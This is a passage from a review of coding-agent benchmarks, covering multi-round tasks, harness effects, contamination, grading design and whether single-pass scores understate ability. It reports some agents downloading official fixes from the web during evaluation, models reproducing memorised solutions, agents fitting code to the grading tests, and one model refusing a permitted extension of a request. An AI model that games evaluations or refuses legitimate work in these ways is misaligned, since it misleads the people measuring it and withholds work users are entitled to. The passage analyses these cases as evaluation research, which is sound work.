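so one attempt earns about 36% of the credit, less than half the single-round score. The result also depends on how many rounds the task's author wrote. The same agent would earn 48% on a five-round task and 22% on a 15-round one.

MT@4 partly offsets this by counting the best of four attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through round i is 1 − (1 − pⁱ)⁴. The average over the eight rounds is about 74%, close to the single-round score.

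Opus 4.7 scored 54.0, between these two figures. If its four attempts had been independent, the 20-point shortfall from 74 would suggest that its own earlier code had lowered its score. If it always failed the same rounds, and these were scattered at random, three extra attempts would add nothing and it would score about 36%. The attempts were far from independent. Across the 13 agents, when at least one attempt passed round 1, all four did 67% of the time. The right figure for comparison is therefore probably below 74, and a score of 54 is compatible with serious harm from earlier code or with none.

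SR weights every round equally, so a 15-round task counts three times as much as a five-round one, while MT@4 weights every task equally. The calculation doesn't adjust for this difference or for any differences in difficulty between rounds.

The fall by round 5 is just as ambiguous. All 26 tasks have at least five rounds, and over a fixed set of tasks, a score that stops at the first failure can't rise. Between rounds 1 and 5, each round's pass rate was about 82% of the previous round's. Starting from reference code, the agents passed between 52% and 57% of rounds 3 to 8. The two figures aren't comparable, because the runs that lasted longest came mostly from the strongest agents and the easier tasks.

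Shen and colleagues' most direct evidence is that agents starting from reference code solved 57% of the rounds they had failed in the multi-round test. The share was 15% for round 1 and 59% for round 7. But the number of failed rounds grows from 886 at round 1 to 2,931 at round 7, even though fewer runs get that far, so the count seems to include rounds the agents never reached. An agent's chance of solving such a round from reference code is its single-round success rate, which averages 51% across the 13 agents, so the stopping rule alone could produce a figure near 57%. A cleaner test would compare round 5 success in runs that had passed rounds 1 to 4 with the same model's success from reference code on the same tasks.

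Shen and colleagues stop at the first failure because later results would reflect both the difficulty of the new request and the difficulty of repairing earlier errors. *FeatureArc* (2026) lets agents continue. Ten agents worked on 73 tasks of 2 to 10 stages, without outside test feedback. In the stages after a failure, they missed the earlier error about 95% of the time. Most of these runs would have kept failing cumulative tests, so stopping early probably misses few recoveries when nobody reports the error.

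Agents handle many more changes in a row when they see detailed test errors. In *StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents built a web server and then received up to 100 rounds of change requests. The score is the number of turns an agent passes before its first unrepaired failure. GLM-5, the strongest of seven open models, passed 4.5 turns on average with the OpenCode harness and no feedback. With detailed test errors and two retries per turn, it passed 57. When told only that some tests had failed, it passed 10.7, so most of the gain came from the details.

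If the chance of success were the same at every turn, 4.5 turns would correspond to a success rate of about 82% per turn and 57 turns to about 99%. A 17-point difference in success rate per turn can therefore produce a twelvefold difference in the number of turns.

However, feedback on one fault doesn't guarantee that the rest of the program is complete. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) tested 12 frontier models on 61 tasks, giving them the requirements all at once, in stages, or in stages with corrective feedback. In 20.9% of cases, a successful repair still left other stated requirements unfinished.

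### The model's own code or correct code

In *SR-Eval*, Zhan, Gao and colleagues (2025) used language models to turn existing Python and Java tasks into 443 tasks of two to five rounds, with tests for every round. Eleven models attempted all the rounds, even after a failure. The prompt contained the model's own earlier code in one condition and reference code for the earlier rounds in the other.

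On tasks that ask for a single Python function, Qwen3-Coder 480B passed an average of 52.3% of rounds with its own code and 66.9% with the reference code. On the Java functions, it passed 56.5% and 68.3%. Both conditions allow one attempt and use the same average, so these gaps are better evidence that a model's own code hurts its results than the gap between SR and MT@4 is.

They may still overstate the harm. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the reference code and the tests, so the reference code could reveal names or formats that the tests expect. Some differences are also noise. In round 1 there is no earlier code, so the two conditions should be identical, but DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode solved 66 of the 142 Python tasks in one and 74 in the other.

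Models rarely completed every round of a task. The highest completion rate on single functions was 22.7%, which DeepSeek-V3.1 reached in Java while passing 53.5% of rounds on average. These tasks average 4.6 rounds, so if the rounds were independent, it would have completed only about 6% of them. Its passed rounds were therefore concentrated in certain tasks. Similar clustering in EvoCode-Bench would raise the expected credit for one attempt above 36%.

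Zhan and colleagues also compared three ways of presenting the history. The full-history prompt contains every earlier request and answer. The code-edit prompt contains only the latest code and the new request, as if the user had opened a new chat. The cumulative prompt lists all the requests so far but none of the model's code. The table gives the average percentage of rounds that Qwen3-Coder passed when working from its own code.

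| Tasks | Full history | Code edit | Cumulative requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 52.3 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Java functions | 56.5 | 58.2 | 58.0 |
| Python repositories | 29.8 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Java repositories | 22.7 | 28.8 | 11.7 |

On single functions, the choice of prompt changed the average by less than 4 points for each of the four models that Zhan and colleagues tested this way. It had more effect on token use. On the Python functions, Qwen3-Coder used 3,975 tokens per task with the full history and 2,040 with cumulative requests.

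The cumulative prompt resembles Laban and colleagues' concatenated prompt, which scored 15 points higher than a conversation on code. The cumulative prompt had no such advantage in SR-Eval. One likely reason is that each SR-Eval request describes a program that makes sense by itself, so the model doesn't have to guess missing details and then build on wrong guesses.

On the 40 Java repository tasks, Qwen3-Coder completed 13 with code edits, 6 with the full history and none with cumulative requests, perhaps because it struggled to rewrite a long function from scratch in every round. Zhan and colleagues' headline result for repositories, a best completion rate of 20%, comes from the full-history prompt, so it understates what the same models achieved with another prompt.

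Later requests can also depend on earlier functions without changing them. In *CodeFlowBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write a program over several turns, reusing functions from earlier turns. The benchmark has more than 5,000 problems from Codeforces and a smaller set from GitHub. The GitHub problems have up to nine turns, according to an earlier version of the paper (*CodeFlowBench*, 2025). Models did significantly worse over several turns than in a single one, and scores fell as the dependencies between functions became more complex. Problems with more complex dependencies also tend to have higher difficulty ratings on Codeforces, so some of the decline with complexity may come from harder problems.

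### Correct and secure code

A program can pass ordinary tests and still be open to attack. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, tested for both correctness and security with the MT-Sec benchmark. They used GPT-4o to turn each of 792 single prompts into three conversations of three turns, 2,376 in total. Expansion conversations add functionality, editing conversations revise an earlier request, and refactoring conversations ask for the same behaviour with better-organised code.

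One original task is to write a function that runs any system command the caller supplies. In the editing version, the user first asks for a function that runs a fixed command, then changes the request to allow any command. All three conversations end with the same goal as the original prompt, so the same correctness and security tests apply. The table gives the percentage of programs that were both correct and secure.

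| Model | Single prompt | Expansion | Editing | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.9 | 30.8 | 41.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.4 | 34.9 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| GPT-5 with the Aider agent | 53.0 | 25.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.1 | 30.9 | 36.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 39.5 |

Rawal and colleagues report a headline drop of 20 to 27%, which roughly matches the leading models' relative loss averaged over the three kinds of conversation. Opus 4, for example, fell from 51.9% to 40.0%, a relative loss of 23%. But they also describe the Aider agent's fall from 53.0% to 25.7% as 27.3%, which is the difference in percentage points, while the relative loss was 52%.

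Adding functionality lowered scores more than changing an earlier requirement did. The grading may exaggerate this difference, because the harness joined the code from all three turns of each conversation that added functionality before testing it, and in some languages a program that defines the same function twice doesn't compile.

Prompt length doesn't explain the losses. In a control experiment on part of the benchmark, the researchers replaced the first two turns with unrelated coding tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 56.8% with the single prompt, 58.0% after the unrelated turns and 38.7% in expansion conversations.

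Refusals explain little of the drop either. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a safe calculator for arithmetic expressions, then refused when the user extended the request to running Python scripts under the same safety rules, though it accepted the equivalent single prompt. Such refusals occurred in 2.7% of its cases, and no model refused when the whole request came in one prompt.

Security reminders helped somewhat. When the last message of an expansion conversation described the relevant weakness and how to avoid it, o4-mini's score rose from 30.6% to 35.5%, still well below the 49.4% it scored with a single prompt and no reminder. Results were worse when models returned only the changed lines, as many coding tools do. In editing conversations, o4-mini's score fell from 48.1% to 37.7%, and more of its working programs were insecure.

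### Sessions rebuilt from real users

In most of these benchmarks, researchers or language models wrote the changing requests, but *SWE-Together* takes them from recorded coding sessions. A language model judges the final repository against a fixed list of weighted goals, and a run passes if it earns at least 85% of the weight. Seven models each attempted all 109 tasks twice. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its runs, GPT-5.5 passed 58%, and MiniMax 2.7, the weakest, passed 40%.

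Even the code from the original sessions passed only about 78% of the 93 tasks for which it was available. One reason is that some goals concern the process, such as finding the cause of a bug before editing, which isn't visible in the final code. Opus 4.8 scored 63%, about 15 points below the original code and 37 below a perfect score.

The benchmark also measures how much the simulated user had to steer the agent:

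User Correction = explicit corrections + 0.2 × milder nudges

Opus 4.8 needed 1.38 corrections per task by this measure and MiniMax needed 2.17. Across the seven models, the correlation between corrections and the pass rate was −0.92. Part of this correlation comes from the test's design, because the simulated user gives more corrections to agents that make more mistakes. No condition gave the agents the complete request upfront, so the scores don't show how much the changing requests lowered performance.

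Only about 1% of the recorded sessions became tasks, because the researchers needed clear goals, a recoverable repository and an outcome they could check. They also dropped sessions in which the user had written most of the final change.

### When the user edits the code

Users often work on the same files as the agent. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examined a collection of real sessions and found that users changed the repository in 59% of cases. It then tested what happens when such a change conflicts with the task.

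For each task, a separate agent wrote a small, plausible edit, averaging seven lines. The edit could not solve the task by itself, and the reference fix had to fail when combined with it. When the model under test opened the relevant code, the harness applied the edit and sent the model a message about it from the simulated user, up to three times per run. Nine models attempted 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, three times in each condition.

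The average share of tasks solved was 7.7 points lower with the conflicting edits than when the models worked alone. Claude Opus 4.8 fell only from 85.2% to 83.3% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 79.2%, while Qwen3-Coder 480B lost 16.5 points. The ranking changed below the top two, with MiniMax M2.7 dropping from third, at 76.5%, to eighth, at 62.7%.

The interruption itself did little harm. Seven of the models lost 0.1 points on average when the edits agreed with the task without completing it, compared with 7.2 points when the edits conflicted. In a smaller test with four models, the messages without an edit changed scores by −2.0 to +3.0 points, while the edits without a message lowered every model's score by 1.0 to 9.5 points.

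Tan and colleagues examined runs that failed on tasks the model had solved alone, and found that the user's conflicting code was still active at the end of 63.3% of them. Opus 4.8 left the conflicting code active in only 17.2% of its failures, and more often replaced it with a wrong fix.

The strongest models were less stable on longer tasks. On 25 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger programming jobs, Opus 4.8 fell from 56% to 46% and GPT-5.5 from 64% to 56%. With two runs per task, these drops are five and four runs out of 50, so they could be due to chance.

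In this experiment the user's edit is always wrong, so the agent earns credit only by overriding it. A real user's edit may reflect what the user now wants, and keeping it would then be correct. The 7.7-point loss therefore measures only how well agents resolve conflicts in which the original issue takes precedence over the edit.

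## One request, many steps

A coding agent can revise its work many times without another message from the user. If a user asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list, the agent might read the project's files, write the function and run it on [5, 5, 3]. It might then find that a similar function in the project drops duplicates, and rewrite its own to match. The user sent one message, so all of this is one turn, but the agent took at least five steps.

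Real runs are much longer. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in one harness and 104 in another, where each step is one call to the model.

### Why the usual labels don't fit

A run like this is zero-shot if the initial prompt contains no demonstrations, but the agent can still find its own by reading a neighbouring function or an existing test in the repository. The harness also adds text that the evaluator didn't write. Liu and Han found that the system prompt and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent), 7,000 in the open-source OpenCode, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

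"Single-pass" fits even less well. The agent gets one prompt and submits one final program, but it gets feedback from every command it runs and can rewrite its code as often as its limits allow. The only feedback it lacks is the results of the hidden tests, which many experiments on iteration supply.

An agent's score also depends on what it can access. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the project's official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. The prompt was the same with and without web access, so a reader could not have told from either label which score came from copying the answer.

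### Revision in hidden text

Reasoning models can revise their code without any tools. Before answering, they write a long text, usually hidden from the user, in which they can draft a function, work through [5, 5, 3] by hand, and start again. Their scores still count as single-pass because the model receives one prompt and returns one answer without feedback. However, that answer may be a revised draft, whereas a 2021 model had to submit its first.

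GPT-5.2 revised its reasoning this way in one of the tasks that OpenAI audited. It first noted that the project's code might predate the `edit_only` parameter, then decided to add the parameter anyway because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. The final program does not show this reversal.

Like the self-review loops of earlier experiments, hidden drafts give the model more chances to catch a mistake but no new facts about the project. An agent can get such facts by running commands that show what a file contains or what a function returns.

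It isn't clear how much hidden reasoning adds once a model can run its code. Liu and Han switched reasoning off for Qwen3.6-35B on the 45 hard tasks. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose by 2.2 points in Claude Code and 3.4 in OpenCode. Even the largest change is weak evidence, because 11 points is about five tasks and two runs of the same setup give different results on about six.

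### From one patch to an agent

SWE-bench began as a single-pass benchmark. In 2023, Claude 2 wrote one patch (a set of changes to the code) per issue, working from retrieved files, and resolved 1.96% of the issues.

In 2024, much of the same team released SWE-agent, a harness that let a model search the project, open and edit files, and run tests. With GPT-4 Turbo, it resolved 12.5% of the same 2,294 issues. The same model resolved 1.3% when it wrote one patch from retrieved files, so the change of conditions raised its score more than ninefold. The best result for any model under the one-patch method was 3.8%. SWE-agent's prompt included a demonstration, a record of an agent resolving another issue, so its 12.5% was a few-shot score.

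Later scores reflect improvements in both models and harnesses. Running every model in the same harness is one way to separate the two effects. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) describes such a comparison, in which the benchmark's maintainers ran the current models in one minimal agent. Scores from a single evaluator can still shift when its harness changes. The research group Epoch AI notes on its SWE-bench Verified page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade aren't directly comparable.

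### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

The audit found two problems, the first of them in the tests. Of the 138 tasks audited, 35.5% had tests that required details of one particular implementation, and 18.8% had tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, one issue reports that a mathematical function misses a root in a certain case, but the tests also cover two other issues that the developers fixed in the same change. Models that fixed only the described issue failed.

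The second problem was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task, while another model checked that the questions didn't give away the answers. All three models being questioned could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini could produce both, including line numbers, from just a task's ID number. The audit shows some memorisation but doesn't establish what share of the tasks it affects.

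OpenAI judged the roughly 82 flawed tasks in the audit, or 16% of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on the Vals AI leaderboard by September 2026, which leaves about 15 failures among 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were flawed tasks, the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. It may have remembered the fixes or guessed the projects' conventions, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. The score is consistent with any of these explanations.

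OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too.

### How FrontierCode 2.0 grades

FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, grades whether a project's maintainers would accept an agent's change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing the requests and the grading criteria. The graders combine several kinds of check:

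| What the check covers | How it works |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Hidden tests run on the agent's code |
| Behaviour, when many designs are valid | A language model first adapts the tests to the names the agent chose |
| The agent's own tests | They must fail on the original code |
| Scope | Limits on which files, and how many lines, the agent may change |
| Build and style rules | The project's own commands must succeed |
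| Quality | A language model reviews the change against written criteria |

Adapting the tests addresses the flaw that made correct fixes fail when they used a different function name. When the task is to add a function, the check on the agent's own tests is weaker than it looks, because any test that calls the new function will fail on the old code.

Maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, which a change must meet to be accepted. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, even if it meets 95% of the criteria by weight. Otherwise, its score is the share of the total weight it meets, so a change that meets 70% scores 0.7.

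One task asks the model to write a function called `LOG_WARNING` that prints warnings and to use it throughout the project. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of each multi-line warning and printed the other lines directly. The output is identical, but the solution failed because a blocker required the whole message to go through the function. Otherwise, a later change to where warnings go would split the messages.

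Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) keeps most of this method but has 43% more blockers and larger tasks. Its reference solutions change 67% more files on average than those in version 1.1. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent should infer from the request and the code. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and a similar function has the same bug, the agent should fix both. The table gives some of the launch scores in percent.

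| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | −21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | −26.5 |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 grew from 10 points to 28. In the original version, Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model reasons), averaged the five scores at each effort and reported the highest average. Picking the best effort after seeing the results slightly favours models that offer more effort settings.

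Unlike a human contributor, the agent gets one request and no review comments. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the SWE-bench changes that pass the tests, but it does not interpret this as a basic limit on capability, because the agents never had a chance to revise. The same caution applies to FrontierCode, which doesn't measure whether the model would have fixed the `LOG_WARNING` problem after a one-sentence review comment.

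### The same model in different harnesses

Some leaderboards now list each score under both the model and its harness. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, a set of 74 tasks carried out through typed commands, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness scored 34.4% and Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code scored 33.8%. Because these two entries differ in both model and harness, comparing them doesn't show how much of a score comes from the harness. Measuring that requires running one model in several harnesses.

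Liu and Han did this with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Most earlier comparisons had run each combination once, so a difference between harnesses could have been ordinary variation between runs. Liu and Han therefore also repeated runs with nothing changed. For five of the seven models, the table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved in each run.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
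|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 11, 10 | 11, 11 | 15, 13 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 18, 18 | 20, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 23, 24 | 21, 24 | 26, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 27, 27 | 21, 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 | 37 |

No harness was consistently best. Switching harnesses changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning one harness. Switching models changed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, the difference was within 5 points, with 90% confidence, in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model.

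A single run could still have shown a difference between harnesses. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that disappeared when the researchers combined the two runs.

Two differences between harnesses were too large to dismiss. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other harnesses. OpenCode doesn't continue a response that reaches the length limit, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and nearly all failed. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, although the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

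The harness had a clearer effect on cost. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode. It solved 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference within the noise. For Opus 5.5, the cost differed by less than 10%.

Other comparisons also found small differences in scores. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates differed by at most 8 points for the same model, while the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) covers tasks made up of successive requests in the same repository. On 58 of them, none of three alternative harnesses scored higher than mini-SWE-agent with any of four models.

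METR (2026) tested whether the companies' own harnesses beat its general-purpose ones. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Its simplest harness, ReAct, lets the model take an action, see the result and repeat. Another, Triframe, has the model propose several actions at each step and has other copies of the model rate them. METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe.

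Neither Claude Code nor Codex did significantly better than the harness METR compared it with. When METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

This null result has limits. METR's versions of the two harnesses had some technical faults, and METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which may suit Codex better. The company harnesses are also designed for a user to check in. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered to do more work if the user wanted, but no user was there to reply.

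### When the harness matters

A harness can make a large difference when a model fills its context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once. Each step adds commands and output to that text. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness. The first kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The second shortened old command output as the window filled, and prompted the model to try something else when it repeated a failing command.

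With a window of 20,480 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B solved 43 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the first configuration and 72 with the second. The second let the model take about twice as many steps, because the first often stopped it before it had finished reading the code. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the model solved 102 tasks with the first configuration and 101 with the second. Three other models also gained from the second configuration with the smaller window. Lewis tested only compressed versions of open models, with one run per task. The second configuration combined several changes, so it's unclear from the experiment which of them helped.

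The weaker harness ended runs early in Lewis's experiment, as in Qwen3.8-27B's losses in OpenCode. A poor adapter between harness and benchmark can have the same effect on a larger scale. Liu and Han cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1% through a minimal adapter and 73.4% through a complete one.

Sessions with many requests may also magnify differences between agent harnesses. On StaminaBench, which counts how many change requests an agent handles before it fails, Sobal and colleagues found that GLM-5 without test feedback passed 6.2 turns in mini-SWE-agent and 1.8 in OpenHands. If the success rate is constant across turns, those counts imply about 86% and 64% success per turn. This 22-point gap is much larger than the gaps Liu and Han found for most models on single requests, but the turn counts don't show what caused it.

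### Feedback and human plans on long tasks

Agents can run hundreds of commands and still settle on a bad plan. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LongCLI-Bench* with 20 command-line tasks, such as building or extending a system, that take an expert more than 1,000 minutes on average. They started with 958 university assignments and 50 work tasks and removed those that Codex could already do, so the low scores describe unusually hard tasks. In many runs, the agent kept proposing superficial fixes, running the same command and getting the same error until it reached its step limit.

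The researchers then compared several kinds of help. In self-correction, the agent saw feedback from the benchmark's tests and tried again, for three rounds in total. In the plan condition, a person gave it the main steps beforehand, without code. With guidance, the agent could ask a person for help up to three times. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the average time in minutes. The second row uses the best of three separate attempts.

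| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex | Minutes | Claude Opus 4.6 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.0 | 8.8 | 16.7 | 17.6 |
| Best of three attempts | 20.0 | – | 25.0 | – |
| Self-correction with test feedback | 40.0 | 26.7 | 55.0 | 43.8 |
| Human plan | 41.7 | 10.7 | 58.3 | 15.4 |
| Human guidance | 45.0 | 25.9 | 58.3 | 39.6 |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0 | 22.4 | 61.7 | 35.4 |

In Feng and colleagues' results, self-correction added 25 points for GPT-5.3-Codex and 38 for Opus 4.6, and a human plan added only 2 to 3 points more. If each condition had three runs per task, as the main experiment did, that difference is one or two runs out of 60. These figures don't support Feng and colleagues' abstract, where they describe the gains from self-correction as marginal and those from human help as significantly higher.

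Extra chances explain only part of the gain from self-correction, since three separate attempts added only 5 and 8 points. But the agents had feedback from the tests that decided the score, so they could fit their programs to those tests.

Human plans mainly saved time. With a plan and no test results, GPT-5.3-Codex solved about as many tasks as it did with self-correction, in 40% of the time, and Opus 4.6 did so in 35%. A plan also reduced how often GPT-5.3-Codex later asked for guidance, from an average of 2.7 times per task to 2.2.

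## Does a single-pass score understate ability?

Retries, test results and clarifying questions usually raise coding scores, so researchers such as Zhang and Kothari conclude that a single attempt understates what a model can do. The argument has five premises:

1. A model's ability is what it can do under reasonable conditions, and not only on a first unaided try.
2. Real use supplies examples, feedback and retries.
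3. Scores rise when an evaluator supplies them too.
4. The rise reflects the model and not the helper.
5. The rise differs between models, so single-pass rankings can mislead.

The conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4 alone. Premise 2 adds that the higher score is the one that matters to users. Premise 5 extends the argument to comparisons between models. If every model gained equally, single-pass scores would be too low but would still rank the models correctly.

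### What counts as ability

Premise 1 depends on how capability is defined. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose roughly that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar tasks. Under either definition, one failed task is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, because the wording may have been ambiguous, the grading program may have misread the answer, or the attempt may have been unlucky.

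Defining ability as success under "reasonable conditions" requires a minimum success rate, because otherwise the phrase can stretch to cover anything. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a task on each try has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries, but few people would call that an ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds. The lower one, near zero, marks a task as effectively impossible for the model, and the higher one separates stable capability from lucky guesses.

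In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) use a simpler rule. They count a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs. A model with a 5% chance of success per run would meet this standard about 2% of the time, compared with 23% if one success were enough.

The choice of threshold affects only some tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Only the tasks it sometimes solved could change category with a different threshold.

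A threshold doesn't settle which kinds of help are reasonable. In its guidelines on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, METR (2024) sorts failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them:

- A spurious failure has a simple fix that works on nearly every task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left.
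- A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, has no obvious fix.
- A trade-off has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

METR advises evaluators to correct spurious failures even during the final test, and to leave the real ones that remain after a good-faith effort. A wrong answer to the "second-largest" task could be spurious or real by this standard. If the request was ambiguous and the model chose a defensible reading, the failure is spurious because the task has a bug. If the request was clear and the model needed a hint specific to this task, the failure is real. METR describes these categories as informed guesses that it has not tested experimentally.

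### Help in real use

Coding agents can run a project's tests and try again without any effort from the user, so premise 2 is secure for test results and retries. It is weaker for help that depends on a person. Few of the practitioners in Midolo and colleagues' survey routinely put examples in their prompts, and Han and colleagues' raters judged only a minority of real user feedback helpful.

Benchmarks also differ from real work in ways that could make a score too low or too high. METR notes that most professional work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code, which its test tasks don't supply. A model with that context might do better than its score. But the test tasks are also cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and automatic grading. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when graded on the work as a whole.

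An evaluator who adds feedback and retries to a complete, unambiguous specification therefore reproduces the conditions of real use that help a model, but not the incomplete or ambiguous requests that make real tasks harder.

### Gains on newer models

Much of the evidence for premise 3 comes from older models, but McFadyen and colleagues tested six released between May 2025 and March 2026, from Claude Opus 4 to GPT-5.4. The models worked on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. After submitting an answer, the model could keep working and submit another, up to 999 times. In one condition, the harness replied only that it had saved the answer. In the other, it also revealed whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, gave a partial score.

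The table gives the gain in percentage points from the first submission to the highest level reached.

| Benchmark | Subject | Answer saved, no verdict | Verdict after each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repository tasks | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 12.7 | 15.7 |
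| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 9.3 | 25.2 |

The verdict made a statistically significant difference only on SWE-Bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. On the two coding benchmarks, the agent could already run code before its first submission, so these gains are in addition to any from the feedback it gathered itself. On SWE-Bench Pro, three or four submissions produced 90% of the gain.

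Raising the token limit above the usual level did little for coding scores. Evaluators typically stop SWE-Bench Pro runs at about 16 million tokens or fewer, and raising that limit to 30 million added 0.3 points. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a larger gain of about 25% on the same two coding benchmarks, but its baseline is a budget of 1 million tokens.

These scores credit a run if any of its submissions was right, so they may partly reflect the number of chances. To check this, McFadyen and colleagues took runs without feedback and graded only one submission from each, such as the last. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. Grading only the last submission did not lower the solve rate on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that reached a correct solution kept it.

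Some of the gain on that benchmark may still come from the flaws OpenAI found in it, because a second guess can happen to match a detail the description omits.

Premise 3 is also false for some kinds of help. Demonstrations lowered Java scores in Cheng and Mastropaolo's experiment, and vague requests for improvement broke working programs in Javaji and colleagues' tests. The premise holds best for retries whose results can be checked and for feedback that describes the fault.

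### The model's share of the gain

The main threat to premise 4 is that a helper who knows the answer can solve part of the problem for the model. In ConvCodeWorld, for example, the expert comments came from a reviewer that could see the solution.

Without a verdict or any other help, models in McFadyen and colleagues' study still gained 12.7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, about 79% of their gain with a verdict. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figure was only 37%. The difference is probably because an agent can run its code but has nothing to check its answer to an expert question against. AISI also finds that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work.

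A rough way to judge how much a helper contributes is to check whether the help closes the gap between strong and weak models. In ConvCodeWorld, expert comments nearly closed the gap for some models, so the comments probably replaced skill that the weaker models lacked. Feedback from test results widened the gap, which suggests that the models did more of the work themselves. This check can mislead near the top of the scale, where all scores converge.

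*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises the possibility that, if an evaluator optimises prompts and tools heavily enough, a model may show an ability that exists only because of that optimisation. Letting a model retry or see test output is far from this extreme, but giving it step-by-step hints about the solution is closer.

### Do the rankings change?

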